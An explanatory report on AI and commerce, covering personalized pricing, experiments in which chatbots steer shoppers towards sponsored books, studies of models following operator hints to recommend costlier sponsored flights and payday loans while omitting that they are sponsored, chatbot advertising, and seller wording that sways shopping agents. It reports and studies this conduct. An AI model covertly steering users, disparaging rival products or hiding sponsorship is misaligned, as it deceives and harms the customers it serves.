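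A shop might pay $60 for a pair of running shoes. At $100, 30% of its regular customers buy them, as do 30% of people who arrive from a price-comparison site. At $120, 27% of regulars buy them, but only 12% of comparison shoppers do. Raising the price therefore increases the expected profit on each regular from $12.00 to $16.20 and reduces it on each comparison shopper from $12.00 to $7.20. A shop that can tell the two groups apart will charge regulars more, however loyal they have been. It can do this less conspicuously by listing the shoes at $120 and sending comparison shoppers a $20 coupon.

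Whether customers lose from this depends on who they are. Suppose Ana would pay up to $140 for the shoes, Beth $110 and Cara $70. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, its best choice is $110. Ana and Beth buy, and the shop makes a profit of $100. Now suppose the shop estimates each woman's limit and sets her price a little below the estimate to avoid losing the sale.

| Customer | Would pay up to | Her gain at a single price of $110 | Personal price | Her gain at the personal price |
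|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $140 | $30 | $130 | $10 |
| Beth | $110 | $0 | $100 | $10 |
| Cara | $70 | doesn't buy | $65 | $5 |

The shop's profit rises to $115. Beth and Cara are better off, and Cara gets shoes she would otherwise have gone without. Ana loses $20, which is more than the other two gain together, so the customers' total benefit falls from $30 to $25. With more accurate estimates, the shop could charge each woman the most she would pay, which would raise its profit to $140 and reduce the customers' benefit to zero.

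The example also assumes that Ana can't buy the shoes elsewhere. If a rival sells the same pair for $115 and she knows it, the shop can't charge her $130. And being willing to pay more doesn't necessarily mean that Ana is rich. She may have a race on Saturday and no time to compare prices.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized prices with ZipRecruiter, which sells job advertising to employers. ZipRecruiter normally charged $99 a month. The economists randomly assigned new business customers prices between $19 and $399, estimated how different kinds of business responded, and then tested personalized prices on other customers.

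The best single price would have raised profit by 55% over the usual price, and personal prices would have added another 19% on top of that, for a total gain of 86%. As with persuasive messages, most of the improvement needed no personal data, because ZipRecruiter had been charging too little. Compared with the best single price, personal prices reduced customers' total benefit, but more than 60% of customers paid less. The pattern is the same as with Ana, Beth and Cara, though ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and households buying groceries may respond differently.

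### Random prices and profiled prices

Companies rarely publish how they set prices, so there is much less evidence on the prices consumers face. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, released initial findings on what it calls surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. Its staff studied documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. These suppliers had at least 250 clients, and their tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items they left unbought in an online basket.

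Staff gave the hypothetical example of a shop that identifies someone as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of her search results. She might then pay more even if each thermometer had the same price for everyone. The findings show that sellers can buy such tools, but not how many shoppers have paid a different price because of them or how large the difference was.

In an investigation published in December 2025, Consumer Reports and the research group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers use Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, to look up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said its price tests were random and didn't use personal data, and it ended them later that month.

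If the prices were random, the volunteers who paid more did so by chance, not because anyone had judged them able to afford it. But if a test assigns an account to the higher prices for months, the same household pays more every week. Random tests can also be a first step towards personal prices, because a seller can use the results to learn who tolerates an increase. ZipRecruiter's personal prices began with such a test.

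When two people see different prices, the shop may be using their personal profiles or testing prices at random. To tell which, an auditor would need many accounts that differ in a known way, say 500 with a new parent's browsing history and 500 without. In a random test, both groups would see the higher price about equally often. If 60% of the new-parent accounts saw it and 40% of the others did, a gap that large would be very unlikely in a random test, and the shop would almost certainly be using the browsing history or something closely related to it.

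## How chatbots talk shoppers into products

A seller whose chatbot writes the product descriptions can influence what a shopper buys, even without a profile of the shopper or a personal price. Salvi and colleagues measured this effect in the e-book study already mentioned, with one experiment in January 2026 and another in February. They registered their predictions and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the data.

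### Five ways to sell a book

The 2,012 participants, all US residents, each picked a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. Because of a logistical problem, they eventually received the price of the book in cash instead, but nobody knew this during the experiments. The software chose the sponsored books at random, and no publisher paid for the sponsorship.

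The first experiment compared the search page with the neutral and persuasive chatbots. Readers told the chatbot what they liked, and both chatbots showed five matching books at a time in a row, with the sponsored one first. The neutral chatbot took its book descriptions from the catalogue.

The second experiment used the persuasive chatbot with two new groups. One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. For the other group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people subtly and to hide that it was doing so.

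Afterwards, everyone said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of those books that were sponsored, averaged over the whole group, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Finally, people could keep their book or swap it for a dollar.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection score | Kept the book |
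|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

Readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so some of the 61.2% would have picked one anyway. If some readers took whatever the chatbot promoted and the rest ignored sponsorship, the first group was about 51% of readers, because 51 plus a fifth of the remaining 49 is about 61. By the same calculation, the chatbot with labels swayed about 44% of readers and the covert one about 26%.

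Each chatbot ran on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models, so the ability to sell books doesn't seem limited to one company's model.

It is less clear how much of the effect depended on conversation, because the persuasive chatbot both talked with readers and wrote slanted descriptions, and no group saw slanted descriptions on an ordinary web page. A shop might sell many copies of a book without any chatbot by praising it and writing a dull line about each of the others. But the chatbot can write new slanted descriptions for every customer in seconds and fit them to what the customer has just said.

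### What the chatbots wrote

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues compared the chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books with those of other books in the same conversation. Three language models checked each description for eleven tactics, and the researchers counted a tactic only if all three models found it. On a sample of the descriptions, the models' labels closely matched those of two human readers.

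When the chatbot had open instructions to persuade, it used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly any of the others, a gap of 96 percentage points. It was also much more likely to link a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes (a gap of 65 points), to make claims about its reputation that nobody could check from the catalogue (43 points) and to cite its popularity (33 points). Plainly false claims, such as an invented award, were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

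The chatbots also made rival books sound less appealing. They were 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats or warnings to rival books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly, with no reason to read them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A chatbot selling running shoes this way might write a paragraph about how well the sponsored pair suits wide feet, then call a rival "a standard road shoe, though some runners find it stiff".

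Hedging about rival books and describing them flatly each predicted success better than praise did. A conversation in which the chatbot hedged about every rival and never about the sponsored book was 21 percentage points more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book than one in which it treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 points for appeals to the reader's own tastes. Praise had no significant association with success.

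Praise may still have helped, but almost every sponsored book received it, so there were few conversations without it to compare. The researchers also didn't assign the tactics at random, because the chatbot chose them in response to what each reader wrote. If a reader says she dislikes long books, the chatbot may add a caveat about a long rival that she was already less likely to choose. The 21 points are therefore an association, and hedging itself could have a smaller effect.

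If hedging does work, shoppers would find it hard to guard against. Most people know to discount an advertiser's praise for its own product. But an advertiser seldom gets to describe its competitors' products too, and a shopper can't tell that a description is unfairly dull unless she already knows the product.

The books also sold without much reasoned argument. Descriptions of sponsored books scored lower than the others on a measure of analytical language. In the large British study of political persuasion, by contrast, telling the model to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive. The difference may come from the subject, since people choose novels largely by taste. A chatbot selling laptops would have more facts to work with.

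Concealment made the chatbot less effective. The covert version described sponsored books in only 29 more words than other books, appealed less often to personal taste and described rival books almost as fully. Differences in the eleven tactics statistically accounted for 57% of the gap in sales between the open and covert versions. A company that wanted to hide its steering would have to give up some of the extra sales, at least with these models.

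### Who notices

Only 22.3% of readers noticed bias in the openly persuasive chatbot. The persuasion itself alerted fewer than that, since about 11% reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Most of the books that suspicious readers named were sponsored (80% for the openly persuasive chatbot and 68% for the covert one).

People noticed the steering much more often in an earlier experiment. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then make a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers instructed the assistant to steer people subtly towards one product without lying. About 61% of people noticed the steering.

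It is easy to notice when a chatbot favours one of only two products. A shopper looking at five books has more to keep track of, and may take the chatbot's praise for one as a sign that it has understood her request. The question may also matter, because Werner and colleagues asked whether the assistant was trying to influence the person's choice, and someone could agree with that while thinking the advice was fair.

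Werner and colleagues estimated that about 36% of people would have switched products if the assistant had pushed the other one. That falls between the shares of readers moved in the e-book experiments, which were 26% for the covert chatbot and 51% for the open one. The two studies agree fairly well about the size of the effect, though one used an older model and imaginary purchases.

The steering had a somewhat weaker effect on people who noticed it, but the effect was still significant. People who notice steering may differ from those who don't, so this comparison can't show what would happen if a warning made everyone notice.

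Advertisements are harder to spot in a conversation that isn't about shopping. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some got replies containing product recommendations, chosen to fit the topic and a profile that the software built from the chat. In the groups shown advertising, 67% to 88% of people noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One person who had asked for a story didn't think a mention of Marvel was meant to sell anything.

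In a study by Tang and colleagues, people using the better of the two models rated replies with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than replies with none. A second group saw the same kind of advertising with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply. About half said they had missed the link, but the group as a whole trusted the chatbot less. Hardly anyone clicked on the link for an explanation. More people asked the chatbot why it was recommending these products, or told it to stop. The study measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases, so it can't show whether the advertising worked.

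### Why the label did so little

In the e-book experiments, the warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A useful effect is still quite possible, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The comparison is also less reliable because the labelled and unlabelled groups took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart, so people were not randomly assigned to see labels. But even a reduction of 15 points would have left 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

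Readers in the e-book study were less likely to overlook the labels than people in the study by Tang and colleagues, because they saw a warning first and each label appeared beside a product. But a label beside a book doesn't show which sentences in the chatbot's description are slanted. The chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which could have reduced the label's effect.

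Research on political persuasion suggests that the content of a disclosure matters a great deal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, it rose by 13.1 points, although 98% of people remembered the label afterwards. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave most people no new information.

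A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested software that marked manipulative passages during the conversation and named the tactic in each one and the hidden goal it might serve. Among 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, those who saw the marks changed their beliefs 78% less than those who didn't.

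A general warning about a chatbot's character seems less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, found that warning users about a chatbot's tendency to flatter made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on them.

The e-book warning was fairly specific, though, since it said that the chatbot would promote certain products and the labels showed which. Its effect may also have been weak because shoppers had little to gain by acting on it. Someone choosing a book usually has no earlier choice to go back to, unlike someone who distrusts a political chatbot and can go back to her previous opinion. A sponsored book may also be the one the shopper most wants to read, and in this experiment the sponsored books were no worse than the others. Labels might help more when the sponsored product is bad, but the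 e-book experiments couldn't test that.

### A book or a dollar

After choosing a book, about a third of the readers in each group kept it and the rest exchanged it for a dollar. The groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot really convinced people, since those who had merely given in to pressure would gladly have exchanged the book for cash.

The result is evidence against the idea that the chatbot left many people with books they didn't want. If persuasion lowered the share of people who kept their book, compared with the search page, the drop was probably no more than about 5 percentage points. But people decided whether to keep their book while the sales pitch was fresh and before they had read any of the book, so their decisions reflect how attractive it sounded, not whether they would have enjoyed it. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied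 with the experience than those who used the search page, but no more confident that the book would suit them.

Participants had little at stake. Two-thirds preferred one dollar to a book that cost several times as much, and in a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. People who care so little which book they get may be easy to steer from one to another.

The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books they had promoted, and let everyone decide again whether to keep their book. The share keeping it fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in eight of those who had kept it. The share fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 points on the search page, though the search page drop was not significant.

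People who had seen the labels changed their minds as often as those who hadn't. They may have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels, or they may have disliked hearing that they had been in an experiment on manipulation. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, though this doesn't settle whether people can be manipulated into a choice they stand by.

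### Dearer products, worse products and real money

No direct replication of the e-book experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026. Several features of the design probably made persuasion easier than it would be in a shop. Participants got the book for free. All five books on display closely matched what they had asked for, so they may have had no strong favourite. The researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas someone buying a $900 laptop can read reviews for a week. Each participant also shopped only once, so nobody could learn from a disappointing recommendation.

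Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The software picked sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser would try to reach the people most likely to want its product. Repeated use could also build trust in a chatbot. The large effects come from models instructed to persuade, so they don't show what a model does when it merely knows that a product is sponsored.

In 2026, Zac and Gal described an experiment in the online publication ProMarket in which 265 participants each had 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within the budget.

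People who used a chatbot spent more. The increase was largest with the customised version, at a little over one euro, or about 7% of the budget. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, the chatbot suggested investing "just a bit more" in something that would last. Clothes bought with a chatbot's help had no better customer ratings than the others. But ratings are a crude measure of quality, since a T-shirt that lasts three years may have the same rating as one that lasts a few months.

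Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour bestsellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often cost more, so a chatbot can raise spending without a sponsor. Chatbot users also reported less trust in the advice they got than search users did, and found the task harder. Readers in the e-book study, by contrast, were satisfied, which may be because that chatbot displayed real catalogue items in the chat itself. The experiment had about 66 people in each group, too few to conclude much about the differences between the chatbots.

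*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot can talk people into something that suits them badly, which the e-book study could not show. It used hypothetical purchases, including a fitness tracker and a weight-loss medicine. Each participant read about a customer's needs and budget, then rated four options before and after talking to an assistant. One option suited the customer. The others were too expensive, required a costly subscription, or looked like a scam.

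In one study, about 60% of decisions shifted to a bad option after people talked to an assistant that was secretly trying to sell them that option. The paper gives two conflicting figures for a neutral assistant, 28% and 36%. Giving the sales assistant a list of psychological tactics made little difference to people's decisions, which suggests that a company could build such an assistant without special expertise. Only 13% of people who used the assistant without the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% of those who used the version with the list. But the study had only 233 participants, some of whom discussed emotional problems instead of purchases, and participants were choosing for somebody else with imaginary money.

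Google DeepMind ran a much larger study in Britain, the United States and India, with small bonuses at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model against text cards slanted in the same direction. In the investment part, people who had talked to the chatbot were more likely to change their minds about two fictional funds and to put bonus money into the strategy they had chosen.

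In the dietary supplement part of the study, a chatbot instructed to manipulate changed more people's preferences than the cards did, but it didn't get significantly more people to give up bonus money for a trial of the product. That choice was the closest the study came to a purchase, so the result suggests that a change in stated preference may not lead to spending. It also bears on whether the e-book chatbot needed a conversation, because a chatbot's advantage can be small or absent when the alternative is slanted text rather than a neutral description.

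The best evidence about real purchases comes from the online retailer where Fang and colleagues found that a chatbot answering questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. More people bought something, but the average basket was no larger. Returns didn't rise and customer ratings didn't fall. The effect was largest among inexperienced shoppers. These results are consistent with the chatbot giving hesitant customers the information they needed, although the researchers couldn't separate the effect of information from the effect of persuasion. The chatbot also had no sponsor whose products it could favour.

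There is little evidence on more expensive products. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of a sales chatbot on 100 websites, including furniture shops with typical orders above $500 and independent hotels. On the sites that took orders or bookings, revenue per visitor was 10% higher with the chatbot than without it, and returns and cancellations did not rise.

There are good reasons to give this result little weight. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the chatbot, did not register the study in advance and had no independent review of the statistics. The paper also gives two different thresholds for one of its main tests. It reports that the company's chatbot earned 16.9% more per visitor than a leading general-purpose model in the same chat window. Combined with the 10% gain over no chatbot, this implies that adding the general-purpose model cut revenue by about 6%,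 which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Fang and colleagues measured. Even if the 10% is right, the trial compared a sales chatbot with no chatbot, so it can't show how far a chatbot could move buyers of sofas or hotel rooms from one seller's product to another's.

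## How payment and sales copy change what AI assistants recommend

In the e-book experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to push certain books. An operator could give a weaker instruction, telling its assistant which sellers pay a commission and suggesting that it favour them, but leaving it to weigh that against the customer's interests. The operator could also sell advertising space in or beside the assistant's answers. Sellers can influence an assistant without paying anyone, because it reads their product descriptions.

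### A hint from the operator

Before a customer's first message, an assistant usually receives standing instructions from its operator in a system prompt, which customers normally can't see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when these instructions conflict with a customer's interests. They had 23 language models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, they told the model that the site earned a commission from certain airlines, picked at random for each trial, and encouraged it to favour those airlines but didn't require it to. A traveller then asked for help choosing between two flights with comparable schedules, one of which was from a sponsoring airline and cost roughly twice as much.

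Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Even 28% is high, because an adviser working only for the traveller would never have recommended the expensive flight. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference. The developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking may no longer hold. But with differences this large, two companies using different models could give their assistants the same instruction and treat customers very differently.

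A model that follows the hint is arguably doing its job. A travel agency can tell its staff to mention partner airlines first, and customers expect some of that. But an agent who recommended a $1,300 ticket when a $600 one was on the same screen would be giving bad advice, and the hint did not require the model to recommend the more expensive ticket.

The models also treated travellers differently according to how well off they seemed. They recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time on average when the request hinted at a privileged occupation, and 49% of the time when it hinted at a disadvantaged one. Wu and colleagues then gave the models explicit figures for the traveller's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted a formula to the results:

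log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = baseline − a × (extra cost ÷ traveller's wealth) + b × commission earned

The log-odds are zero when the probability is 50% and rise as the probability rises. The weight *a* measures how much the model responds to the cost for the traveller, and *b* measures how much it responds to the site's income. An extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but 0.35% for someone with $200,000. Most models responded to this difference, but they responded much less consistently to the commission.

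Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. With a commission of 1%, it recommended the sponsored flight in 15% of trials to a traveller with $500 and in 93% to one with $200,000. With a commission of 20%, the figures were 10% and 90%. So the model wasn't maximising the site's income. Once the system prompt had named the sponsors, it recommended them mostly to people who could afford the fare. (Maier and colleagues also point out that their baseline for this model, 0.81, is close to the original 0.86. But they entered wealth into the formula differently, so the two numbers don't mean the same thing.)

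A rich traveller gets nothing for the extra $700 either, even though this pattern looks considerate towards poorer travellers. The effect resembles personalised pricing, because the site offers everyone the same fares but steers richer customers to the more expensive one. When a traveller could afford only the cheaper flight, the models in the original study still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

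In another experiment, the traveller had already chosen an airline and asked the assistant to book a flight with it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the more expensive sponsored flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81 to 94% of trials, depending on the traveller and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but the models could still influence the choice through what they praised and what they left out. Grok described the sponsored flight more favourably in about 95% of the replies that mentioned it, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. However, Claude nearly always failed to disclose that the flight was sponsored, and the models on average left this out about 65% of the time.

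The most worrying results concern payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, often to people who have trouble borrowing elsewhere. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote such lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. That condition gave the model an easy reason to leave them out. Claude 4.5 Opus left them out in at least 99% of trials, while the other nine models recommended the loans in at least 60% of trials.

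GPT-5.1 never promoted a sponsored study service to someone who wanted help with a maths problem, but it recommended the payday loans in 71% of trials. An operator who had tested only the study service would have concluded that the model was safe to use with sponsors.

### How the judging changed the numbers

These studies produce too many replies for people to read them all, so both teams used a second language model as a judge to label most of them. For example, the judge labels whether a reply recommends the sponsored flight.

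Maier and colleagues reran the experiments on ten newer open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and all ten did so more often for travellers who seemed well off. These results support the original findings, but the team's first attempt, which followed the original paper's description, had given very different numbers.

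At first, the judge could write only 64 tokens, or roughly fifty words. One judge used up this limit on reasoning before it could answer, so it returned a blank. The software counted every blank as "unclear", which resulted in a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%. With a higher limit, the rate from the same judge was 65%. The software also stored some tested models' replies as empty because it didn't read the field containing their answers.

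A different mistake affected the measure of whether the assistant had revealed the sponsorship. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning, which the customer would never have seen, often repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The judge counted this as telling the customer, so models appeared to hide the sponsorship only 3% of the time. After the researchers removed the reasoning, the open models hid it in an average of 72% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

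Even with these faults corrected, the results depended on which model judged the replies. GPT-4o found a sponsored recommendation in 47% of the same 1,000 replies, while an open model found one in 65% and a smaller OpenAI model in 71%. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a reply is a recommendation if, for example, it praises the sponsored flight and then says that the choice depends on the traveller's budget. The percentages are useful for comparing models scored by the same judge, but they are poor estimates of how often real customers would get bad advice.

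For the payday test, Maier and colleagues searched the replies for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan" instead of using judges. They found a match in all 200 replies from the OpenAI models and in 958 of 1,000 from the open models. But replies that warn users against payday loans also count as matches. The researchers read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even if none of them was a warning, the true share of warnings could be as high as about 10%. Even with an error that large, most replies would still promote the lenders.

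### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers can undo the operator's hint by adding a sentence to their request. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added, in summary | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
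| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective request asked for a table and told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open models, that instruction worked nearly as well without a table, so most of the improvement probably came from giving the model a clear rule rather than from the table credited in the paper's title. No one tested a request for a table alone.

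Few purchases can be settled by a rule as simple as choosing the cheapest acceptable option. A runner with wide feet may need advice on which shoes are acceptable before she can ask for the cheapest. A table could still help her by putting prices side by side and making omissions easier to spot, but it can contain only what the assistant has found. In this experiment, the prompt included both flights. If a booking site's software passes only sponsored flights to the model, even a neutral table will list only those.

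The operator can also tell the model to put the customer first. On GPT-4o, a system prompt that did this cut sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, a smaller reduction than any of the four customer requests achieved. Wu and colleagues found that most models responded to such instructions, but GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the system prompt told it to consider only the customer. Operators therefore still have to test whether their instructions work.

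### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI says that payment does not influence ChatGPT's answers at all. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes ads that are labelled and separate from the answer. OpenAI began showing them in February 2026 to American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, and by August it had added Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, users' past chats and their earlier responses to ads, and users can turn this personalisation off. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. People on the free plan can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

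OpenAI at first kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company was allowing some health and finance ads by August, and counts four changes to its ad rules since March.

Outside researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa checked part of OpenAI's account in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026). They ran 91 simulated accounts through more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, and that most promoted a company in general rather than a particular product.

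Accounts that represented lower-income users saw more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so an income $30,000 higher would cut the odds by about 45%. The researchers couldn't tell why. They found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

The audit found about three ads for every hundred conversations, but ads are much more common when people ask commercial questions, such as which running shoes to buy. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that the search-marketing company SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found that ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode each showed ads on 25 to 30% of commercial queries.

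It is harder to check whether payment changes the answers themselves. Two marketing sources offer weak evidence that it doesn't. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that answers didn't cite 88% of the advertisers whose ads appeared beside them. Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* reports a similar result from 550 queries by Floodlight, which sells advertising services. If advertisers were buying recommendations, the answers would probably mention them more often. But a brand that ChatGPT already recommends has less reason to buy an ad, which would also keep the overlap low.

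A better test would ask an assistant the same questions from many accounts before and after a company starts advertising, and compare the results with those for similar companies that don't advertise. If the assistant began to recommend the advertiser more often but not the others, payment would be the likely cause. Ordinary users can't run such a test. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that without access to OpenAI's training data, users can't tell whether the company has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product.

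OpenAI's rivals have made different choices. Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational version of search. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Google insisted in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the separate Gemini app. That may have changed by September, when The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) listed Gemini among the chatbots that advertising was moving into. Microsoft has put ads in its Copilot assistant, and Amazon in its shopping assistant, Rufus, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*.

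None of these accounts describes Anthropic as selling ads. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) lists 173 past and present ad networks for AI agents and chatbots. The list, compiled in November 2026, includes services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, but none from Anthropic.

### Advertisements inside the answer

Ads that stand apart from the answer may be easier to ignore, which gives companies a reason to move them into the text. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what readers think of ads placed there. In each of 258 conversations, they put the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions two at a time, once with a "Sponsored" label on the ad and once without.

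People generally disliked the positions that made an ad easy to notice. When ads were labelled, people's preference shifted towards ads at the end of the answer, which suggests that a label makes an ad in the middle more irritating. A company that wants ads inside its answers therefore has a commercial reason to leave the label off. But the study only compared positions, so it can't show how much readers would prefer an answer with no ad.

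Auctions that insert promotions into the model's sentences slow the reply because advertisers have to bid repeatedly while the model is writing. Xu and colleagues designed an auction that avoids most of this delay by having advertisers bid in advance on broad subjects. A simulated version with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

However, bids on broad subjects are imprecise. Suppose a budget airline would pay $2 to reach a reader who wants a cheap seat and nothing to reach one who wants business class. If readers of passages about airlines are split evenly between the two, the airline bids the average, $1, on the subject. It may win a place in an answer about business trips, where its ad is useless, and lose one in an answer about cheap family holidays, where people might want to see it. Bidding on narrower subjects reduces this error.

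Ads included in an AI assistant's answers are hard to detect from the quality of those answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), by Tang and colleagues, found that telling a model to include ads in its replies lowered its scores by only about 2% on some standard tests. A company could therefore have its assistant promote products constantly and still do well in published rankings of AI models.

### Sentences that sell to software

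Sellers can influence what a shopping agent recommends without paying its operator, because the agent reads product pages and sellers write much of what is on them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much money a single sentence on such a page is worth.

When two products are otherwise equal, adding even a weak sentence to one of them can make an agent pick it almost every time. This makes it hard to compare sentences by counting how often the agent picks the product. If two sentences each lead the agent to pick it 98% of the time, the count doesn't show which sentence is stronger.

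Buecheler and colleagues therefore raised the price of the product with the sentence, in steps of up to 26%, until the agent chose it only half the time. They call this increase the sentence's price equivalent. Suppose two pairs of headphones cost $100 each, and one listing adds "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." The agent picks that pair 98% of the time at $100, 70% at $108, and 40% at $112. The share falls by 30 points between $108 and $112, so it reaches 50% two-thirds of the way along, at about $110.67. The sentence's price equivalent is about $10.67, or nearly 11% of the original price.

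In the experiments, six sentences or phrasings each won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 product, the weakest would offset a price increase of $1.60 and the strongest an increase of $21.40. A phrasing that wins less often at equal prices can even offset a larger price increase. When one listing said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", the positive version earned one of the largest premiums in the study, although at equal prices it won less often than a claim that only a few items were left in stock.

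A premium doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. If 10,000 people really bought the headphones, that is evidence they are good. But the two statements about returns contain the same information, so the premium there comes purely from the wording. The agents also had only the seller's word for the popularity claims, so a false claim would presumably earn as much as a true one.

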